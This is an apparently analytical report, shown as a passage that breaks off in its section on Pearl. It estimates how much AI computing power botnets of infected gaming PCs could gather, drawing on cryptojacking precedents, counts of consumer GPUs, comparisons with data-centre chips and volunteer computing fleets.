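# Consumer gaming GPUs in botnets: how much computing power malware could gather

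## What a botnet of gaming PCs is and how its computing power is counted

A botnet is a set of computers that carry the same malware and that one operator controls remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. The word combines "robot" and "network", according to the glossary entry *Botnet* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Some of these computers are gaming PCs, which contain a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does a very large number of simple calculations at the same time. Manufacturers developed GPUs to draw images, but the same kind of arithmetic runs artificial intelligence (AI) models. Hundreds of millions of PCs have a consumer GPU, meaning a graphics card or laptop graphics chip sold for gaming rather than for data centres. How much AI work a botnet operator could get from these GPUs depends on several quantities, and past criminal cryptocurrency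 mining provides evidence for only some of them.

### How operators earn money

Operators use botnets to send spam, knock websites offline with floods of traffic, and steal passwords and card numbers (NIST). Some rent the whole network to other criminals (TechRadar, *What is a botnet?*). Others rent out the victims' home internet addresses, so that a customer's traffic appears to come from an ordinary household (Sophos, *What is a botnet?*).

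Most of these businesses have little use for a fast computer. *Botcoin* (Huang, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2014), the first large-scale study of botnets that mine Bitcoin, explains that spam and click fraud (faking clicks on advertisements) make money from distinct internet addresses, while mining makes money from computing power. An old laptop is about as useful to a spammer as a gaming PC, but not to a miner, which makes mining the closest precedent for a botnet that runs AI.

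Interpol defines cryptojacking as a crime in which someone secretly uses a victim's computing power to generate cryptocurrency. The owner pays for the electricity and may notice a slow or overheating machine. *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, 2019) separates two forms of it. In one, a script on a web page mines in the visitor's browser and stops when the visitor leaves. The other form, the only one that produces a botnet, uses malware that keeps mining for as long as it remains on the computer.

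Cryptocurrency miners compete to solve a puzzle attached to each new block of transactions, and the first to solve it receives newly created coins. A miner feeds one number after another into a hash function, which scrambles any input into a fixed-length result, until a result falls below a set threshold. The more guesses a miner makes per second, the better its chance of winning. Huang and colleagues estimate that a single PC would need more than a hundred years to win a Bitcoin block alone. Miners therefore join pools, which share out the guessing and divide each reward in proportion to the guesses contributed. A botnet operator has every infected machine guess for a single account, which the pool pays.

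Mining cryptocurrency on a botnet earns little per machine. In Huang and colleagues' data, the income from one ordinary processor mining Bitcoin fell from about 20 cents a day to a fifth of a cent. The Register (2014) reported a security company's estimate that mining would raise the profit from a hypothetical botnet of 10,000 devices from $11,000.00 to $11,007.61. Other coins paid better. CyberScoop reported on a botnet of 15,000 machines that brought in around $25,000 a month, or about $1.67 per machine. Alex Snoeren, a co-author of *Botcoin*, told UC San Diego that if mining ever became very profitable "it could reinvigorate the malware industry". Similarly, an operator will switch to AI work only if it earns more than the alternatives, or if someone wants the computing power itself.

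### Why some coins use graphics cards and others do not

Every Bitcoin guess runs the same sequence of operations on a different input. A specialised circuit can run a fixed sequence like this more efficiently than a general-purpose chip, according to the design document of RandomX, Monero's mining puzzle. Companies built such circuits, called application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), and Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil describe how these made home computers useless for mining Bitcoin. The designers of later coins tried to prevent a repeat by writing puzzles that depend on parts an ordinary computer already has, and the part they chose determines which chip mines the coin.

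Ethereum's designers chose a mining puzzle whose speed depends on how fast a computer reads from memory, not how fast it calculates, as *Mining algorithms* on Ethereum's website explains. Graphics cards have unusually fast memory, so Ethereum became a coin mined on graphics cards. Its developers switched mining off in 2022, but a hijacked card can still earn smaller coins. Ethereum Classic kept a version of the old puzzle, with a data file that grows slowly enough for cards with 4 gigabytes of memory, according to *EtcHash* (2026), a glossary entry from the mining pool Kryptex. In Ravencoin's puzzle, the guessing rate depends on both the memory speed and the calculating power of a graphics card, according to Kryptex's *KawPow* (2026). That puzzle derives from the design in *EIP-1057*, an Ethereum Improvement Proposal, which was intended to use almost every part of an ordinary card.

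Monero mining, by contrast, suits central processing units (CPUs) better than graphics cards. Since 30 November 2019, each guess has required the computer to generate and run a chain of short random programs, each derived from the previous one's output. The programs contain branches, points where the next step depends on an earlier result, and they keep their working data in the small, fast memory inside the processor. Each guess also involves 16,384 reads from a table of about 2 gigabytes in main memory. Chip makers have spent decades making CPUs good at this kind of work. A graphics card gets its speed from applying one instruction to many numbers at once, which it can rarely do with random programs.

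The Monero Project's *Mining Monero* calls CPUs "much more efficient" than GPUs. CoinCalculators' *RandomX Algorithm*, which is not a very careful source, lists about 5,500 guesses a second for an RTX 4090, one of the fastest gaming cards ever sold, and 22,000 for a Ryzen 9 5950X desktop processor. The RandomX project measured 5,770 for an Intel Core i9-9900K, a desktop processor from 2018, so the 4090 mines Monero at about the same speed as a CPU four years older.

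Specialised machines for mining Monero exist, although the Monero Project still says they are impossible. WhatToMine's *Monero (XMR)* lists one from September 2023, the Antminer X5, that makes 212,000 guesses a second, nearly ten times the rate of the Ryzen. CoinPro's *Monero Under Pressure* reports that Bitmain announced a successor in January 2026 and that Monero's developers are responding with a second version of the puzzle. Neither the machines nor the new puzzle makes graphics cards better at mining Monero.

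Interpol names Monero as the main coin that criminals mine on personal computers. A botnet of 100,000 Monero miners is therefore evidence of 100,000 processors, but it may include very few graphics cards that could run an AI model. The RandomX project notes that the 2-gigabyte table excludes small devices such as cameras and routers, which make up much of many large botnets, but an office PC with no graphics card can still mine Monero. Microsoft (2026) observed that mining campaigns had long favoured volume over precision, and reported one campaign as a departure because its operators sought out PCs with discrete graphics cards, which are separate and have their own memory. Estimates of usable GPUs should therefore be much lower than counts of infected machines from before that shift.

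### The units

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these that a chip does per second. A mid-range gaming card of recent years does roughly 30 trillion FLOP/s. A person doing one operation per second, day and night, would need about 950,000 years to do what the card does in one second.

The figure of 30 trillion is the chip's peak rate, and it is meaningful only for a stated numerical precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. Sixteen bits give about three significant digits and 32 bits about seven. AI models work well with the less precise numbers, and chips process them much faster. The H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip that is the usual yardstick for AI computing, peaks at 67 trillion FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and at 989 trillion in the 16-bit arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia's datasheet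 lists a higher 16-bit figure, 1,979 trillion, with an asterisk because it applies only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros in a regular pattern, which lets the chip skip them. Most work doesn't meet this condition, so comparing one chip's asterisked figure with another's plain figure usually overstates the first chip's relative speed by a factor of two.

One H100-equivalent is 989 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s. On paper, 33 of the 30-trillion cards add up to one.

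A card can work at full speed only on data that fits in its own memory, called VRAM. A common gaming card has 8 gigabytes of VRAM, as much as the main memory of a basic laptop, and an H100 has 80.

An AI model consists largely of parameters, adjustable numbers that determine its output. Training makes the model by adjusting them repeatedly, and inference runs the finished model. A common rule of thumb for language models is that inference takes two operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) and training takes six. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a 300-word answer of about 400 tokens takes 6.4 trillion operations, or a fifth of a second on the 30-trillion card at its peak rate. Training the same model on a trillion tokens would take that card 51 years at the same rate. Both would take longer in practice because no card sustains its peak rate. One hijacked PC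 might be of some use for inference, but training requires so much more computation that it needs a great many PCs working together.

### The argument and the formula

Someone who could run AI on a botnet would not have to buy chips, or to open an account with a cloud company that might ask questions. The argument that this is a realistic prospect has five premises:

1. The world's consumer GPUs add up to a great deal of computing power.
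2. Malware can hold a worthwhile share of them.
3. The cards can work for many hours unnoticed.
4. The work fits in their memory.
5. Home internet connections can carry the coordination between machines.

From these it follows that botnets form a compute reserve, a stock of computing power that an operator could turn to AI.

Cryptojacking is good evidence on the second and third premises, since operators have held large numbers of machines and kept them busy, but it provides very little evidence on the fourth and fifth. Mining consists of independent guesses. Miners exchange only short messages with their pool, and if one PC drops out, the others lose nothing. Running a model too big for one card, or training one across thousands of cards, requires machines to exchange large amounts of data and wait for one another. A botnet that succeeds at mining therefore won't necessarily succeed at AI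 work, and whether it does may well depend on the kind of work.

The quantity to estimate is usable compute, the average FLOP/s that remain after all the losses:

usable compute = infected machines × share with a suitable card × peak rate × duty cycle × fraction of peak achieved

The first two factors together give the botnet's reach, the number of suitable cards under its control at the same time. Reports of botnets often give the total number of machines ever infected, which can be much larger because of churn, the rate at which owners clean, switch off or replace their machines. If malware infects 1,000 PCs over a year and each stays infected for a month, the operator controls about 83 at any moment. Which cards are suitable depends on the job, so the fourth premise enters the formula here. A card with 8 gigabytes of memory may suit a small model but be useless for a bigger one.

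Duty cycle is the fraction of all hours in which a card does the operator's work. It already accounts for the hours when the PC is off or its owner is playing a game, so subtracting them again would count them twice. The fraction of peak achieved accounts for the time the chip's arithmetic units spend waiting for data, either from within the card or, when machines have to cooperate, from the network. The fifth premise enters the calculation through these network delays.

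A small case shows how quickly the factors bite. The inputs are round numbers for illustration, not measurements.

| Factor | Value | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Infected machines | 1,000 | 1,000 PCs |
| Share with a suitable card | 40% | 400 cards |
| Peak rate | 30 trillion FLOP/s each | 12 quadrillion FLOP/s |
| Duty cycle | 8 hours in 24 | 4 quadrillion FLOP/s |
| Fraction of peak achieved | 30% | 1.2 quadrillion FLOP/s |

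The 400 cards are worth about 12 H100-equivalents on paper, but they deliver 1.2 quadrillion FLOP/s on average. Data-centre chips also fall short of their peak. An H100 running at 40% of its peak delivers about 396 trillion FLOP/s, so the whole botnet of 1,000 PCs does the work of about three H100s. Comparing the botnet's average output with an H100's full peak would understate its power as little more than one chip, while the on-paper figure of 12 overstates it.

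The formula multiplies its factors together, so errors in them multiply too. A card's peak rate is easy to look up, but if the other four factors are each set at twice their true value, the result is 16 times too high. Cutting the duty cycle from eight hours to two is enough to lower the example to 0.3 quadrillion FLOP/s, less than a single working H100. On the original assumptions, each infected PC contributes an average of 1.2 trillion FLOP/s, or 4% of one card's specified peak. To match 1,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak, an operator would need to control about 330,000 infected PCs at once.

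## How many consumer GPUs there are and what they add up to

About 200 million consumer GPUs are in use. Their combined theoretical peak is roughly 8 × 10^21 FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic used for AI models, equal to that of about 8 million H100s. Both figures could be off by a factor of two.

The figures in this section come from two counts of the consumer GPUs in use. One starts from the cards that manufacturers sell, and the other from the people who play PC games. The counts have different weaknesses, so it's worth doing both.

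### Counting from sales

The market-research firm Jon Peddie Research counts add-in boards, the separate graphics cards that plug into desktop PCs. It sells its estimate of the installed base in a $3,000 report but publishes quarterly shipments for free. The hardware news site TechPowerUp (2024) reprinted the firm's figures for the first two quarters of 2024, 8.7 and 9.5 million boards. Jon Peddie Research's *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Down in 3Q24* (2024) gives 8.1 million for the third. At that rate, about 35 million boards ship each year.

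Sales then rose to 44.8 million boards in 2025, according to *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2026). The same report gives 11.2 million for the third quarter of 2026. *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2026) gives 12.5 million for the second quarter, 10% more than the first. The first nine months of 2026 therefore add about 35 million boards.

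Shipments have averaged 42 million boards a year since the start of 2024. The year before was weaker, as Nvidia's shipments in the second quarter of 2024 were 62% higher than a year earlier, so 40 million a year is a reasonable round figure for the longer period. The firm's releases aren't always consistent. *PC GPU shipments declined -3.6% quarter to quarter* (Peddie, 2026) puts the fall in desktop board shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at 4%, while the board report puts it at 9.9%, a difference of less than a million boards.

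How long a card stays in use is much less certain, but the firm's forecasts imply 4.0 to 4.7 years. After the second quarter of 2026, it expected 193 million boards to be in use at the end of 2030. If sales shrink by 2.5% a year from their 2025 level, as it also expected, that equals the sales of the 4.7 years up to then. The same arithmetic gives 4.0 years for its 2024 forecast of 119 million boards in 2028, and 4.5 years for the forecast of 152 million in 2029 in *Global add-in board market* (Peddie, 2025).

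Other evidence suggests that cards last longer. AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023), an estimate from a research project on the future of AI, assumed an average of six years, though its evidence was anecdotal. Some cards last far longer. The GTX 1060 went on sale in 2016, and 1.53% of surveyed gaming PCs still had one in July 2026, according to TweakTown's *GeForce RTX 5070 is now the third most popular desktop gaming GPU* (2026). High prices may be extending lifetimes further. Jon Peddie said in a statement carried by I-Connect007, an electronics trade site, that customers were putting off replacing their PCs and cards. Four years is a sensible low estimate, five a central one and seven a high one.

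Gaming laptops have to be added, because their graphics chips are built in and don't count as boards. Data on them are poor, and the best available substitute is the ratio of laptops to desktops among PC gamers. In the January 2026 list from Steam (2026), the online shop where most PC gamers buy and start their games, 11.8% of machines have laptop versions of Nvidia's three newest generations and 38.9% have desktop versions, or about three laptops for every ten desktops. This ratio leaves out older generations because many of their laptop chips have the same name as the desktop card.

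Borrowing this ratio makes the two counts slightly less independent. The ratio may also be too low, because many people buy a laptop with a discrete GPU for work or study and never install Steam. Tom's Hardware's *Discrete graphics card sales hit four-year record despite soaring memory prices* credits laptops with sustaining the market. The high case therefore doubles the ratio to six in ten.

| Count from sales | Low | Central | High |
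|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop boards sold per year | 40 million | 40 million | 40 million |
| Years in use | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Desktop boards in use | 160 million | 200 million | 280 million |
| Laptops per desktop board | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| All consumer GPUs in use | 208 million | 260 million | 448 million |

Sales figures cover only new cards, so they count a resold card once. But they include cards that never reached a gamer. Cryptocurrency miners bought gaming cards in bulk, and small AI companies still run them. If a tenth of all boards went to such businesses, the central count would fall by 20 million. The count also includes cards in drawers and in PCs that nobody switches on. All these errors make the count too high, so the true figure is more likely to be below 260 million than above it.

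### Counting from players

Valve, which owns Steam, surveys its users' hardware every month and publishes the share of machines with each graphics chip, but not how many users those shares represent. Valve announced 132 million monthly users for 2021. A reader's comment under Tom's Hardware's *Radeon RX 9070 XT finally appears in Steam Hardware Survey* mentions a population of over 100 million, though this is weak evidence. The central case assumes 130 million users.

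In Valve's January list, 77% of machines have an identifiable discrete GPU, and 12% use graphics built into the main processor, which are far too weak to matter here. The remaining 11% are mostly rare models that Valve groups as "Other". Counting half of that 11% as discrete brings the share of machines with a discrete GPU to 83%, or about 108 million machines.

Some PC gamers don't use Steam. Judd (2026) notes in *Steam Hardware Survey* that most do, so the total number of PC gamers is less than double the number on Steam. The central case multiplies Steam's number by 1.5, which is only the midpoint of the possible range of 1 to 2.

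| Count from players | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam users | 100 million | 130 million | 150 million |
| Share with a discrete GPU | 77% | 83% | 88% |
| All PC gamers per Steam user | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Consumer GPUs in use | 77 million | 162 million | 264 million |

This count leaves out people who own a gaming card but don't play, and it counts a person's gaming desktop and gaming laptop as one machine. Households that share a PC between several accounts may inflate it. Because this count is probably too low overall and the count from sales is probably too high, the central estimate is their geometric mean (the square root of their product, which suits estimates that differ by a ratio), about 200 million. The low case is 125 million and the high case is 350 million.

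The most common criticism of the Steam survey is that gamers opt into it. Valve (2010) thanked those "who chose to participate", and TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) still carries a warning that participation is voluntary. A bigger practical problem is that the mix of participants changes from month to month. *8月Steam硬件调查* (吕, 2026), a Chinese article on the August 2026 results, puts the RTX 5070, a mid-range Nvidia card, in 3.77% of machines. *The RTX 5070 is now the most popular GPU on Steam* (Murtaza, 2026) puts it at 5.86% in September. By November it had fallen to 3.68%.

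Two percentage points of 130 million users is 2.6 million cards, so the RTX 5070's rise in September and fall in October don't reflect real changes in how many gamers own one. TechPowerUp connects the September peak with a surge in users whose language is Simplified Chinese, and Lilly (2026), in *GeForce RTX 3060 Surges Past RTX 5070 In Wild Steam Survey Reversal*, also blames shifts in which regions took part. Such swings have little effect on an estimate of worldwide computing power. If one card's share rises by two points and the others shrink in proportion, the average computing power per card changes by less than 2%.

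The survey's separate table of memory sizes deserves less trust than its table of card models. In November, according to TechPowerUp, the shares of cards with 8 and 12 gigabytes each rose by about 8 points and the share with 16 gigabytes fell by more than 9, yet the table of card models hardly changed. Judd suspects a sampling error or a change in detection. It is safer to infer memory from the card models, which range from 2 gigabytes or less to 32.

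### What the cards can compute

Converting a number of cards into FLOP/s requires choosing a numerical precision, and that choice is complicated for Nvidia's gaming cards. AI models spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers, which means multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up thousands of results. Since the RTX 20 series of 2018, Nvidia's gaming cards have had dedicated circuits for this, called tensor cores. These take 16-bit numbers as input but can keep the running sum in either 16 or 32 bits.

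Using 16-bit instead of 32-bit sums affects accuracy. In the common 16-bit format, 2,048 plus 1 is still 2,048, because the format can't represent 2,049. A long sum of small numbers can therefore stop growing partway through, so training normally uses 32-bit sums. The tensor cores on GeForce cards, Nvidia's gaming line, run at half speed with 32-bit sums. An RTX 4090 peaks at about 330 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit sums and 165 trillion with 32-bit sums. An H100 doesn't slow down, and its peak of 989 trillion is for 32-bit sums, so a fair comparison uses the 32-bit figure for the gaming cards too.

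On that basis, an RTX 4060, the mid-range card in the earlier examples and one of the most common on Steam, reaches 30 trillion FLOP/s. The average is higher because a few very fast cards raise it. An RTX 5090, for example, counts as much as seven RTX 4060s.

The table below groups the models in Steam's January 2026 list by generation, which for Nvidia's RTX cards is shown by the first two digits of the model number. The rates are approximate averages, weighted by how common each model is. The laptop rates are the roughest, because each laptop maker sets its own power limit. The table leaves out the about 1% of machines whose Nvidia chip the list doesn't identify.

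| Cards | Share of Steam machines | Average peak rate (trillion 16-bit FLOP/s) | Share of total computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 50 series | 10.7% | 65 | 24% |
| Nvidia RTX 40 series | 20.7% | 50 | 36% |
| Nvidia RTX 30 series | 19.3% | 32 | 22% |
| Nvidia RTX 20 series | 5.1% | 30 | 5% |
| Older and cheaper Nvidia cards (GTX, GT) | 12.5% | 7 | 3% |
| AMD cards | 7.8% | 35 | 10% |

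The average discrete card in this list does 38 trillion FLOP/s, and that average has since risen. 吕 reports that the RTX 50 series had reached 17.88% of machines by August. If those cards replaced typical older ones, the average rose to about 41 trillion. The central case uses 40 trillion. The low case uses 30 trillion, because people who play on Steam probably own better cards than people who have a discrete GPU but rarely play.

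| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer GPUs in use | 125 million | 200 million | 350 million |
| Average peak rate | 30 trillion FLOP/s | 40 trillion FLOP/s | 40 trillion FLOP/s |
| Total | 3.8 × 10^21 FLOP/s | 8 × 10^21 FLOP/s | 14 × 10^21 FLOP/s |
| H100-equivalents | 3.8 million | 8.1 million | 14 million |

With 16-bit sums, the RTX cards' rates would double and the other cards' rates would not change. This would nearly double the central total, to 15 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or 15 million H100-equivalents. The larger figure can be relevant because someone running a finished model can sometimes accept the lower accuracy, but any comparison with the H100's 989 trillion FLOP/s should mention that difference in accuracy. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, without tensor cores, the total is about 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

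Old cards add little computing power. TechPowerUp (2023) reprinted an estimate that manufacturers had sold over 2.10 billion graphics cards since 2000, ten times the central count, but most of those are scrap. The GTX and GT cards still in use are 16% of the discrete cards in the table and provide 3% of the computing power. If desktop cards last seven years instead of five, and all 80 million extra cards are GTX or GT cards, the count from sales rises by almost a third, but the central total for computing power rises by only 7%. Service life, the least certain input to the count, therefore has less effect on the total FLOP/s. The high case gives every card the average rate, which overstates what old cards add.

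Losing the fastest cards to businesses would reduce the total more per card, but still not by much. The RTX 4090 and 5090, the gaming cards that AI companies want most, provide about 7% of the computing power in the Steam mix. If gamers' PCs had none of them, the total would still be above 7 × 10^21.

So the first premise holds comfortably. A botnet with 1% of consumer GPUs would have 2 million cards, worth about 81,000 H100-equivalents on paper. If the cards ran eight hours a day at 30% of peak, as in the earlier example, they would do the work of about 20,000 H100s running all day at 40% of peak.

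### Workstations

Workstations are PCs built for engineering, film and scientific work. Their best graphics cards use the same chips as gaming cards but have much more memory and run 32-bit sums at full speed. Nvidia's RTX 6000 Ada has 48 gigabytes of memory, and its successor has 96. An RTX 6000 Ada does about 364 trillion FLOP/s, more than a third of what an H100 does.

Very few workstations appear in data about gamers. Steam's January list names every chip with a share of at least 0.16%, and no workstation card is among them. With 130 million Steam users, each workstation card is in at most about 200,000 of their PCs. But most workstations are in offices where nobody installs Steam, so the list is weak evidence of how many exist. Jon Peddie Research's public totals for graphics boards don't separate workstation cards from gaming cards.

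Workstations can hardly change the total. A million with an RTX 6000 Ada would add about 370,000 H100-equivalents, or less than 5%, and most workstations have a much cheaper card. Ten million with cards averaging 40 trillion FLOP/s would add 5%. Workstations could matter for work that doesn't fit into the memory of a gaming card, where a few thousand of them may be more useful than a far larger number of ordinary gaming PCs.

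### Earlier estimates

AI Impacts made the most careful earlier estimate of total GPU computing power, in April 2023. It took consulting firms' estimates of worldwide GPU spending and multiplied each year's spending by the FLOP/s that a dollar bought that year. It then removed the chips that had probably failed, assuming lifetimes spread around six years. The result was 3.95 × 10^21 FLOP/s for all GPUs in the first quarter of 2023. Adding Google's AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), raised the total to 3.98 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

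The estimate ranged from 1.41 to 7.77 × 10^21. For the low end, AI Impacts assumed that chips last three years, a figure from data centres. For the high end, it assumed that every GPU sold since 2010 still worked. It warned that it couldn't see how the consulting firms had counted, and in December 2024 it added that the figures probably describe peak rather than typical performance.

AI Impacts' best guess from 2023 is almost identical to the 4 × 10^21 that the 200 million consumer cards reach in 32-bit arithmetic, the precision AI Impacts used for GPUs. The match is mostly a coincidence, because the 2023 figure is more than three years older than the new estimate and includes data-centre chips and probably also the graphics built into ordinary processors. The 2023 figure still supports the new estimate's order of magnitude, since it is based on spending rather than numbers of cards.

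Around 2021, a forum user posted a simpler calculation, multiplying 12 million cards a year by five years and by 20 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s per card, the rate of an RTX 2080. The user concluded that GPUs in active use, including those in data centres but not laptops, added up to less than 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Jon Peddie Research now counts about 12 million cards in a single quarter, so the user may well have mistaken a quarterly figure for a yearly one. With 40 million cards a year, the same calculation gives 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Laptops and faster cards account for the remaining gap to 8 × 10^21.

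### Compared with data-centre chips

The research institute Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips the big makers have sold, mainly by dividing revenue by price. Its estimates exclude gaming cards. It estimates that, up to October 2025, Nvidia sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s (the H200 is an H100 with more memory) and 2.54 million chips of the next generation, Blackwell. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave figures of 4 million and 3 million for the same two groups outside China.

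A Blackwell chip is roughly as fast as 2.5 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, so Epoch AI's figures add up to 10.7 million H100-equivalents, or about 11 million with the older A100 chips. These totals exclude TPUs, chips from AMD, Amazon and Huawei, and the slower versions that Nvidia made for China. The world's gaming cards at that date added up to perhaps 7 million H100-equivalents.

In January 2024, gaming cards were well ahead of AI chips, with some 5.5 million H100-equivalents against 1.3 million. Nvidia's AI computing revenue in the year to that month was $38.9 billion. H100s made up about 80% of it at an average price of about $30,700, which comes to about a million H100s. The A100s sold the year before add about 0.3 million H100-equivalents. The AI total then grew about 3.4-fold a year, reaching 11 million in October 2025. The gaming total grows much more slowly. If the number of cards in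 use stays constant, the spread of the RTX 50 series raises it by about 15% a year. The January 2024 gaming figure is worked back at that rate.

| Date | Consumer GPUs (H100-equivalents) | Nvidia's main AI chips (H100-equivalents) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 5.5 million | 1.3 million | 4 to 1 |
| October 2025 | 7 million | 11 million | 2 to 3 |
| October 2026, if growth continued | 8 million | 36 million | 2 to 9 |

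The last row assumes growth of 3.3 times a year, slightly below the pace of the previous two years. Shipment figures are roughly consistent with that. Peddie estimates that 3.75 million data-centre GPUs shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, 29% more than in the second. If the average one had the computing power of 2.2 H100s, which is less than a Blackwell chip has, the industry shipped as much AI computing power in those three months as all the world's gaming cards contain. Some of the 3.75 million may be weaker chips, in which case shipping that much took slightly longer than three months.

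In January 2024, a botnet with 1% of all gaming cards would have had about 4% as much computing power on paper as Nvidia's main AI chips combined. By October 2026, a botnet with the same share of gaming cards would have had about 0.2% as much as those chips.

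## What owners have lent or rented out willingly

The largest fleet of consumer GPUs ever to work on one task mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum. It had about 20 million cards in 2022, roughly 10% of those in use, but most were in machines built for mining. Gamers who lent or rented out the card in their own PC supplied far fewer, at most a few per cent of the world's cards and probably under 1%.

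Fleets like these are useful for estimating how large a botnet could get because their owners installed the software on purpose, left their machines on and put up with the noise, heat and electricity bills. A covert operator can't count on any of that and would struggle to build a larger fleet. A larger one is still possible, though, because malware doesn't need the owner's permission.

### Unpaid volunteers

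Folding@home is a research project that simulates how proteins move, using volunteers' computers. Its software downloads a small piece of a simulation, works on it for tens of minutes to a few days, and sends back the result. As in mining, the pieces don't depend on one another, so the computers never have to wait for each other. Volunteers earn points in a public ranking but no money.

Folding@home had about 30,000 devices at the start of 2020, when it began working on the virus that causes COVID-19. More than 400,000 joined within two weeks, according to the project's *2020 in review, and happy new year 2021!*. On 13 April the project announced on Twitter that it had reached about 2.4 exaFLOPS (2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s), as Windows Central's *Folding@home coronavirus project is 15 times faster than any supercomputer* (2020) reported.

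The 2.4 exaFLOPS figure exaggerates how much was running at once, because the project's website counted every machine that had returned a result in the past 50 days (Shilov, 2020, *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale*). On 25 March that count came to 435,563 GPUs, nine in ten of them in Windows PCs, and a total of 1.55 exaFLOPS. At the same ratio of GPUs to computing power, 2.4 exaFLOPS would be about 670,000 GPUs. The project's scientists counted only machines that had taken part within three days, and put the peak at about 280,000 GPUs, 4.8 million processor cores and 1.01 exaFLOPS (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021, *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*).

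The unit also makes the totals look larger. They are "x86-equivalent", which means they count the operations an ordinary processor would need for the same work. In operations the chips themselves performed, the March total was only 0.77 exaFLOPS. On the other hand, Zimmerman and colleagues credited each GPU with just 1.67 trillion FLOP/s of its own, a third of what a GTX 980 from 2014 can do. Because the totals are machine counts multiplied by fixed rates, the count of 280,000 is the more useful figure. That many average cards today would have the theoretical computing power of about 11,000 H100s.

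By early summer, Folding@home's total had dropped to 1.71 exaFLOPS. Volunteers in the Folding@home forum thread *Over 2 exaflops!* (2020) blamed hot weather, the first power bills and fading interest. The real decline probably began much earlier if the website still used its 50-day window, because a volunteer who quit in mid-April would have stayed in the total until early June.

Some machines also sat waiting because Folding@home's servers couldn't keep up. About 6 terabytes of results arrived every hour, and staff had to shift some effort from setting up projects to moving data off the servers, according to a tweet from the project's director, Greg Bowman, in TechSpot's *Folding@home project passes 2.4 ExaFLOPS, more than the top 500 supercomputers combined* (2020).

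### Ethereum miners

Nobody counted the cards that mined Ethereum, but the network's hash rate, the total number of guesses per second, gives a good estimate. It reached 1,000 trillion a second (TH/s) in 2022 and had fallen to around 850 TH/s just before mining ended on 15 September that year, according to Coin Metrics' *State of the Network* (2022). Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum's Merge Completed Without a Hitch, GPUs Are Free* puts the final rate at about 900 TH/s, which would take 9.5 million RTX 3080s. The article suggests that the real number of cards was closer to 20 million, since many miners used slower ones.

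Measurements of mining hardware support that guess. For *Ethereum Emissions*, McDonald (2021) collected thousands of benchmarks from miners and found that the median card drew 109 watts. Cards typically made 0.38 to 0.48 million guesses per second for each watt, depending on the data used. An average card therefore made 41 to 52 million guesses per second, and 900 TH/s required 17 to 22 million cards. A few specialised machines also mined Ethereum, so the number of graphics cards was slightly lower. Hashrate Index (2022) valued the network's hardware at $8 billion. If there were 20 million cards, that is $400 each, which is a plausible price.

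Most of these cards were not in gaming PCs. McDonald examined about 70,000 machines a day in one mining pool in late 2021. Machines slow enough to have a single card made up 31% of the total but did 3% of the mining, while those with roughly six or more cards did 74%. If the whole network resembled this pool, single-card machines contributed the equivalent of about 600,000 average cards in 2022. Assuming gamers also owned every mid-sized machine raises the estimate to 5 million. Some miners gave many machines the same name, which could hide a few more gamers among the large operations.

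Miners ran their GPUs for money, and most stopped when the income fell. After the Merge, the change that ended Ethereum mining, the smaller coins paid too little to support them all. Ethan Vera of Luxor, which ran an Ethereum mining pool, had estimated that only about 100 TH/s of mining capacity would find another profitable use. He said 20% to 30% of miners shut down almost immediately, according to The Block's *GPU miners left searching for profit post Merge*. A month later, only 23% of former Ethereum miners were still mining anything, according to DSHR's Blog's *The Power of Ethereum's Merge* (2022).

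### Gamers who rent out idle cards

Salad, an American company, pays gamers to let their PCs run other people's AI work while they are away. Customers rent the graphics cards by the hour, and owners can take their share through PayPal or as games and gift cards. The cards range from the RTX 3060 to the RTX 5090.

Published figures for the size of this network differ widely. Trend Hunter's *Salad.com Turned 400 Million Idle Gaming PCs Into an AI Cloud* (2026), an article written with the help of AI, gives 60,000 GPUs active daily. Salad's homepage, *The orchestration cloud*, gives just over 16,000, and another Salad page gives 11,000. A company has no reason to understate its size to customers, so 16,000 is the better figure.

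Far more people have tried Salad than use it on any given day. Its homepage says that over 450,000 GPUs have contributed since 2018, about 28 for each one now active. In April 2022, Salad had a million downloads and 30,000 machines active daily, according to efactory's *Salad Raises $17 Million Series A Funding Round* (2022).

Low pay is one likely reason. Salad's cheapest cards rent for 1.5 cents an hour, and the owner receives only part of that. A card drawing 109 watts, the median in McDonald's benchmarks, uses about 1.6 cents of electricity an hour at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Faster cards rent for more, but the owner of a slow card could easily lose money.

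Salad may also not have enough work for many more gamers. Civitai, an image-generation site and a large customer, needs only about 600 of Salad's cards to make 10 million images a day.

### Pearl

Pearl is a cryptocurrency that rewards miners for multiplying matrices, the large tables of numbers used in AI models. It is the closest precedent for using scattered gaming cards for AI work, though it resembles that work less than its promoters suggest.

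A miner chooses two matrices of whole numbers between −64 and 64 and publishes a fingerprint of them so it can't change them later. It then adds random-looking noise derived from the fingerprint, multiplies the matrices and feeds pieces of the result into a hash function. As with Bitcoin, a low enough output wins new coins. Other computers check that the miner multiplied correctly, but not that the numbers came from an AI model.

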